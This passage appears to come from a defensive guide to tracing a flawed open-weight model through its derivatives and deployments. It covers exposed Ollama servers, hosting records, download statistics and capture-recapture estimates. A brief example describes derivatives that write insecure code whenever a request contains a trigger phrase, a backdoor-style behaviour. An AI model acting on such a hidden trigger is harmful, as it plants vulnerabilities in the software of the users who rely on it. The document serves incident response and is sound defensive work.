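Some people run models on their own machines with Ollama, a popular free program, and leave its server open to the internet. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos group reported finding more than 1,100 such servers, about a fifth of them with models ready to use. In January 2026 the security groups SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. The second figure is much larger partly because it counts every server seen over months of scanning, including many that were online only briefly.

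An open Ollama server returns a list of its models to anyone who asks, with each one's name, size, architecture, precision and a hash-based identifier. An identifier that matches a known release is strong evidence of an identical copy, while a matching name is weaker evidence because the owner can choose it freely. Sending the server test prompts goes further than reading the list, because it uses someone else's computer without permission and may be illegal. Scans for open servers miss any that are behind a firewall.

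### Who could find the rest

The useful evidence for most private derivatives is in business records. Suppose three organisations have built on Heron. A software company fine-tuned it on a hosting company's platform and sells the result as Dunlin. An insurer fine-tuned a downloaded copy on its own servers. The maker of a translation app put a quantized copy, taken from someone's re-upload, into its product.

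| Derivative | The hosting company | Heron's developer | The organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlin | Has the training job, with base, date and customer | Knows only if a licence or contract requires a report | Customers know the name Dunlin, perhaps not Heron |
| The insurer's model | Knows nothing | May have an employee's download request | Knows, if someone kept a record |
| The translation app | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | The app's maker knows the re-upload's name; its users know nothing |

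Hosting companies have the best records for models trained on their platforms. A host can search for training jobs that started from the flawed base, then for later jobs that started from the resulting models. These records are probably accurate, because the platform had to load the right weights to run each job. The host can still miss the flawed base if a customer uploaded it under another name.

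A host usually can't hand over the list, since its contracts protect customers' identities and plans. Instead, Heron's developer can send the host a warning with the file hashes and dates of the flawed revision, and the host can forward it to the affected customers without revealing who they are. The host could also report how many customers it warned, although a small count may identify someone.

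Base developers have a limited view of who builds on their models. Some require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model, but the resulting list doesn't show who went on to build something from it, and it omits everyone who used a re-upload. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence permits commercial use, so a company can build on the model without negotiating an agreement with Moonshot. A developer that has a list can use it to send a warning, but publishing it would expose people who may only have downloaded a file, and privacy law may forbid publication.

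**Deployers**, the organisations that put models to use, are the only ones who can find in-house derivatives. A bill of materials would make this quick, but only if it traces each model back to its base. Before 20 March 2026, a company with an otherwise perfect inventory would have listed "Composer 2, from Cursor", and a search for its base, Kimi K2.5, would have missed it. Deployers therefore have to ask suppliers which base each version uses and to report any change. A supplier that considers its base a trade secret could instead agree to say whether a disclosed flaw affects its product.

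Regulators may be able to demand information or access that others can only request. Richardeau and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation. To get full access to a model, regulators must show that it is necessary and proportionate, and concerns about security and intellectual property are likely to delay it. During an urgent search, a warning relayed by the host would probably reach the affected companies sooner.

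## Estimating how many deployments and users are reached

A list of derivatives doesn't show how many people a flaw affects, because one derivative may run only in an automated test while another answers questions for millions of customers. Nobody can observe a flawed model's full reach directly, so investigators count traces of use, such as mentions in code, downloads and public applications. Each of these counts misses some uses and includes others more than once.

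### Tracing 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues made the broadest attempt to trace flawed models into use. They started from all 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. That is about 0.6% of the hub, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories in late February, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026).

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for repositories containing each model's exact name, then looked for software packages from those repositories. They also read `base_model` tags to find child models and searched Hugging Face Spaces, small web applications that run on the hub.

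| Place | Flagged models found there | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories with 21,313 mentions |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Declared children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Public applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Adding up the last column would count some uses twice, because the packages come from repositories that are already in the first row. Most of the packages are container images, which companies often use to run software in production.

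Four of the 136 parent models account for about half of the 419 children. An image-recognition model called YOLO11 has 100 children, and the next three models have 50, 32 and 24.

These figures mostly cover flaws in files and loading code, which a scanner can find by reading the files. The scanner doesn't cover poisoned training data, so the study can't show how far learned behaviours spread. The researchers also found child models by declared tags alone, and fewer than 30% of models on the hub have such a tag.

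The code search has a similar gap. It used the names of flagged models, and only 43 of the 419 children had been flagged themselves. A repository that uses one of the other 376 isn't counted in the total of 5,040 unless it also names a flagged model. Someone tracing a learned behaviour would have to repeat the search with the name of every derivative.

### One classifier in 449 repositories

Excluding test models, the most-mentioned flagged model is lxyuan/distilbert-student, the sentiment classifier with the unsafe pickle file described in the first section. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 mentions of it in 449 repositories, or 9% of the repositories in the study. It also appears in 82 Spaces, and five repositories publish container images that contain it.

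The open-source automation platform activepieces, one of the projects that use the model, names it in a plugin and publishes container images built from that code. Whether those images are dangerous depends on how the plugin uses the model. If the plugin only sends text to a copy running elsewhere, it never opens the pickle file on the user's machine.

The classifier's 24 declared children have 11,925 downloads, over half of the 22,963 for all 419 children in the study. If the flaw is in the file, the four children that had moved to safetensors are probably unaffected and the other 20 need checking. If the flaw is a bias that the classifier learned, changing the format would not remove it, so all 24 are suspect.

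### From a name in code to a running model

A model's name can appear in a repository that never runs the model, for instance in a test or a long list of models. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. Real use could be higher, since programs in other languages can run models too. In the five software frameworks they checked for unsafe loading, they found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard against malicious pickle files.

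Jewitt and colleagues made a similar check on a much larger set of models. They found model names in Python files from 194,674 GitHub repositories and confirmed that 167,959 (86%) contained code that loads a model. This is much higher than the share that remained in the other study, partly because they had already limited their search to Python files. Only 66,819 repositories, about a third of the original number, both contained such code and had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

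Code searches also miss private repositories and names that a program assembles at runtime, so Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as a likely lower bound on exposure. That is reasonable for mentions, but the count of 5,040 repositories isn't a lower bound on deployments, because many of them may never run the model.

### What a download count measures

The download figure on a model's page counts requests for certain files, not users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub normally counts requests for a model's `config.json`, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. A program can therefore add a download just by checking whether its saved copy is up to date.

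The rules differ for some formats. The hub counts each GGUF file separately, so a user who copies a repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the hub doesn't count a download if the code fetches only the weight file and not the file the hub tracks.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes the public figures as "not deduplicated by user". These invented cases show how much a month's count can differ from actual use.

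| Event | Downloads counted | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| A build server loads the model 200 times a day to test some software | 6,000 | No users |
| One person copies a repository with ten GGUF files | 10 | One user |
| A cloud company downloads the model once and serves it from its own copy | 1 | 500 business customers |
| A bank gets the weights from a mirror site and puts them in its app | 0 | Two million users |

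*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of the use of open language models, describes the same problems. Automated pipelines and bots inflate download counts, particularly for small models. Cloud services may cache the weights, a large deployment can count as a single download, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

#### Five years of download logs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the most detailed download data, covering 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers used Hugging Face's internal logs, which count at most one download per user per model per day. If the hub recognised the build server in the table as one user, the server would add 30 downloads a month under this rule instead of 6,000.

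The rule doesn't remove all automatic traffic. For instance, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. The researchers' main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up over a million of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of downloads.

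Both filters make sense for measuring popularity, but they could exclude affected models from a flaw search. A company may still be running a three-year-old model, and a hospital may be using a derivative with 50 downloads. The researchers acknowledge that downloads don't directly measure deployments.

The base model's own download count also leaves out people who downloaded it from someone else's repository. Three groups that repackage models for easier use (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) had over 22% of downloads among models created in the last year of the study. To include such copies, an investigator can add up the downloads of the whole family. The study does this by following each model's declared parents up to the root, but for a merge it follows only the first parent listed. If the flaw came from another parent, the merge's downloads go to the wrong family. The total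 also counts a person three times if they try three versions of a model.

#### Changing totals and private logs

Even all-time download totals can fall. In June 2026, a user reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the total for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total had fallen by 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee called the decreases a known issue. Investigators should save the figure they use, with its date, and note whether it covers all time or the last 30 days.

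A base model's developer can get closer to counting users. Hugging Face sells organisations a log of every request for their models, with scrambled account names or network addresses. The developer could use it to filter out obvious build servers and count distinct downloaders. But the log covers only the organisation's own repositories, and the developer can't use the scrambled names to contact anyone.

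Companies that download models get less information. Hugging Face shows an organisation how much data each member downloaded, but not which repositories or revisions. A company therefore can't tell from these figures whether an employee downloaded the flawed April weights of Heron.

### Measures that rank models differently

Different measures of use can rank models differently, so the choice of measure can affect which flaw seems most urgent. Lambert and Brand report that Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek had the largest share of the text processed by open models in January 2026, at 31.1%. Llama's share was zero in these data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month.

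SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the report on about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, ranks the model families in yet another order. Llama was the most common family on those servers, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma2. Someone who looked only at OpenRouter would have concluded that a flaw in Llama hardly mattered.

Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures of use still correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. This supports using downloads to compare large model families over time. It gives much weaker support for using them to estimate the use of a single derivative, because one build server or one large customer can completely change the estimate.

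### Estimating how many derivatives are still missing

Investigators can also use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many derivatives they have missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

A search for derivatives uses two lists instead of the two catches. Suppose 300 models declare Heron as an ancestor, a separate scan of weights finds 240 derivatives, and 180 models are on both lists.

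| | Found by the scan | Not found by the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 180 | 120 |
| Not declared | 60 | Unknown |

The two lists together contain 180 + 120 + 60 = 360 models. Of the 240 that the scan found, 180 (75%) are declared. If 75% of all derivatives are declared, the 300 declared ones are 75% of the total, so the total is 400. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ models with m in common, the estimate is

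N = n₁n₂ / m = 300 × 240 / 180 = 400

About 40 derivatives are therefore on neither list.

A common variant, the Chapman estimate, corrects a bias that matters when the overlap is small. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the formula and its variance:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

var(N) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For Heron, the estimate is again 400, with a standard error of 9.4 and a 95% interval of about 381 to 418. The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the method's other conditions hold.

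*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used the method to count cases, lists those conditions. An investigator can at least partly check the following of them.

- **Every case is real.** If 20 of the 60 models that only the scan found are false matches, the correct estimate is 300 × 220 / 180 = 367. False tags distort the estimate too.
- **The population doesn't change.** The hub grows every day, so both lists should come from the same snapshot.
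- **The matching is correct.** Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, studied lists of diabetics in which typing errors hid some matches. If renamed repositories hid 20 of the 180 matches here, the estimate would rise to 300 × 240 / 160 = 450.

The study also requires the two lists to be independent. This is the hardest condition to meet in a search for derivatives.

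### Lists that catch the same models

Declared derivatives are probably more likely than undeclared ones to turn up in the scan, which would mean the two methods are not independent. A careful developer names the parent and uploads the weights in a standard format that the scanner can read, while a careless one may leave the card blank and upload an old format that it can't. Both methods then tend to find the same well-kept models and miss the same neglected ones.

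Suppose Heron really has 600 derivatives, half of them well kept and half neglected.

| | Derivatives | Declared | Found by the scan | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well kept | 300 | 270 | 195 | 175.5 |
| Neglected | 300 | 30 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 240 | 180 |

The two lists are independent within each group, and the totals are the same as before. The formula still gives 400, so the estimated number missing is 40, while the actual number is 240. The well-kept models inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

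An investigator who can tell the groups apart, perhaps by file format, can estimate each one separately. The formula then correctly gives 300 for each. But an overlap of four or five models is too small to estimate the neglected group reliably.

The degree of dependence can be written as an odds ratio, θ. This is the odds that the scan finds a declared derivative, divided by the odds that it finds an undeclared one. If x is the number of derivatives on neither list,

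θ = 180x / (120 × 60), so x = 40θ

| θ | Derivatives on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 380 |
| 1 (independent) | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 80 | 440 |
| 3 | 120 | 480 |
| 6 | 240 | 600 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, so we can't tell from the lists which value of θ is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, make this point about the method in general. They recommend stating the assumption and showing how the estimate changes with it. They advise against publishing an estimate if no assumption is defensible.

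#### When one list feeds the other

An investigator can also create dependence between lists by accident. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when one source refers people to another, as when the police send drug users for treatment. Those people are on the second list only because they were on the first, so this overlap provides no information about the size of the population.

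The same thing happens if an investigator uses the declared list to decide which models to scan. Suppose someone hand-picks 30 declared models that the scan missed, confirms them, and adds them to the scan's results. The scan's list grows to 270 and the overlap to 210, so the estimate falls to 300 × 270 / 210 = 386, even though the number of Heron derivatives hasn't changed. To avoid this, the investigator should choose models for the scan without looking at their tags.

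#### Adding a third list

A third list can help measure the dependence. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) uses three or more lists for this purpose when it estimates how many people were killed. Suppose the makers of 50 derivatives write to Heron's developer after the disclosure. Of these derivatives, 20 are on both earlier lists, 10 are only declared, 5 are only in the scan, and 15 are on neither. Among them, θ is (20 × 15) / (10 × 5) = 6. If the same ratio holds for all the other derivatives, the total is about 600.

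That last step is also an untestable assumption, and it can produce badly wrong estimates. Jones and colleagues used three lists with a total of 192,551 people to estimate the number of problem drug users in England. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest estimate. That figure was more than three times an earlier published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible.

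Giving a range is therefore more honest. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes a way to do this for several lists. The analyst sets a limit on how strong the remaining dependence could be and reports an interval. For Heron, an investigator who thinks θ lies between 1 and 6 would report 400 to 600 derivatives.

None of these figures include private models, so the estimate of 400 is for the public hub only. A fine-tune on an insurer's own servers cannot appear in hub records or a scan of the hub. The number of such private derivatives does not affect the overlap between the two lists and cannot be estimated from it.

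### A floor, a central estimate and an unknown part

A single figure for reach would hide these differences in the evidence. For each quantity, a report can instead give a floor that the investigator has confirmed, a central estimate that is the best guess at the total, with the assumption behind it, and a written description of what the figures leave out.

Suppose the investigator confirms that all 360 models on the two lists descend from Heron, tests each one, and finds the flaw in 252 of them, or 70%.

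| Quantity | Floor | Central estimate | Unknown part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on the hub | 360 | 400 if the lists are independent; 600 if θ is 6 | Any that neither method could find |
| Affected derivatives on the hub | 252 | 280, or 420 if θ is 6 | Whether the missing models have the flaw as often |
| Public applications running one | 31 | None | Applications whose code doesn't name the model |
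| Private deployments | 3 | None | Organisations that haven't replied or don't know |
| Monthly users | 40,000 | None | Users of every service that hasn't given a figure |

The central estimates for affected derivatives apply the 70% figure to the estimated totals. Doing so is a guess, because neglected models may have the flaw more or less often than well-maintained ones.

The last three rows have no central estimate because no method supports one. Multiplying downloads by a typical number of users per download would be unreliable because that number ranges from zero for a build server to millions for a popular app.

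If two services report 40,000 and 25,000 monthly users, the floor for users is 40,000, because the same people may use both. The sum of 65,000 is justified only if the two groups can't overlap. Public applications can also be counted more than once, because one application may use several affected models. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the 1,239 Spaces had 1,766 links to flagged models.

### Ranking by severity and exposure

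Raw counts are also a poor guide to whom to warn first, which depends on how much harm the flaw could do in a particular deployment (severity) and how easily someone could trigger it there (exposure). The invented deployments below use Heron derivatives that write insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase.

| Deployment | Downloads a month | Severity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Chat in an automated software test | 6,000 | Low: nobody uses the code it writes | Low: the inputs never change |
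| Public demo of Heron-Chat | 900 | Medium: visitors may copy the code | High: anyone can type the phrase |
| Osprey as a programming agent at a bank | 1 | High: it edits the bank's software | Medium: it reads documents from outside |

The bank should hear first, although it accounts for only one download. The automated test can wait.

The scan of Ollama servers shows how much such a ranking can narrow the work. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once in 293 days, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, which lets a model run code or reach other systems, so a flaw there could do more harm than one that only affects text. SentinelLABS identifies about 5,000 servers that are highly capable and online 87% of the time on average. If a flaw affected all the servers equally, the owners of those 5,000 should be warned first.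 Some will be hard to reach, because SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for nearly a fifth of the servers.

It helps not to combine severity and exposure into one score, because the quickest remedy may differ between deployments. The demo's owner can take it offline within minutes. The bank may depend on its agent, but while it waits for a clean model, it can require a person to approve the agent's software changes.
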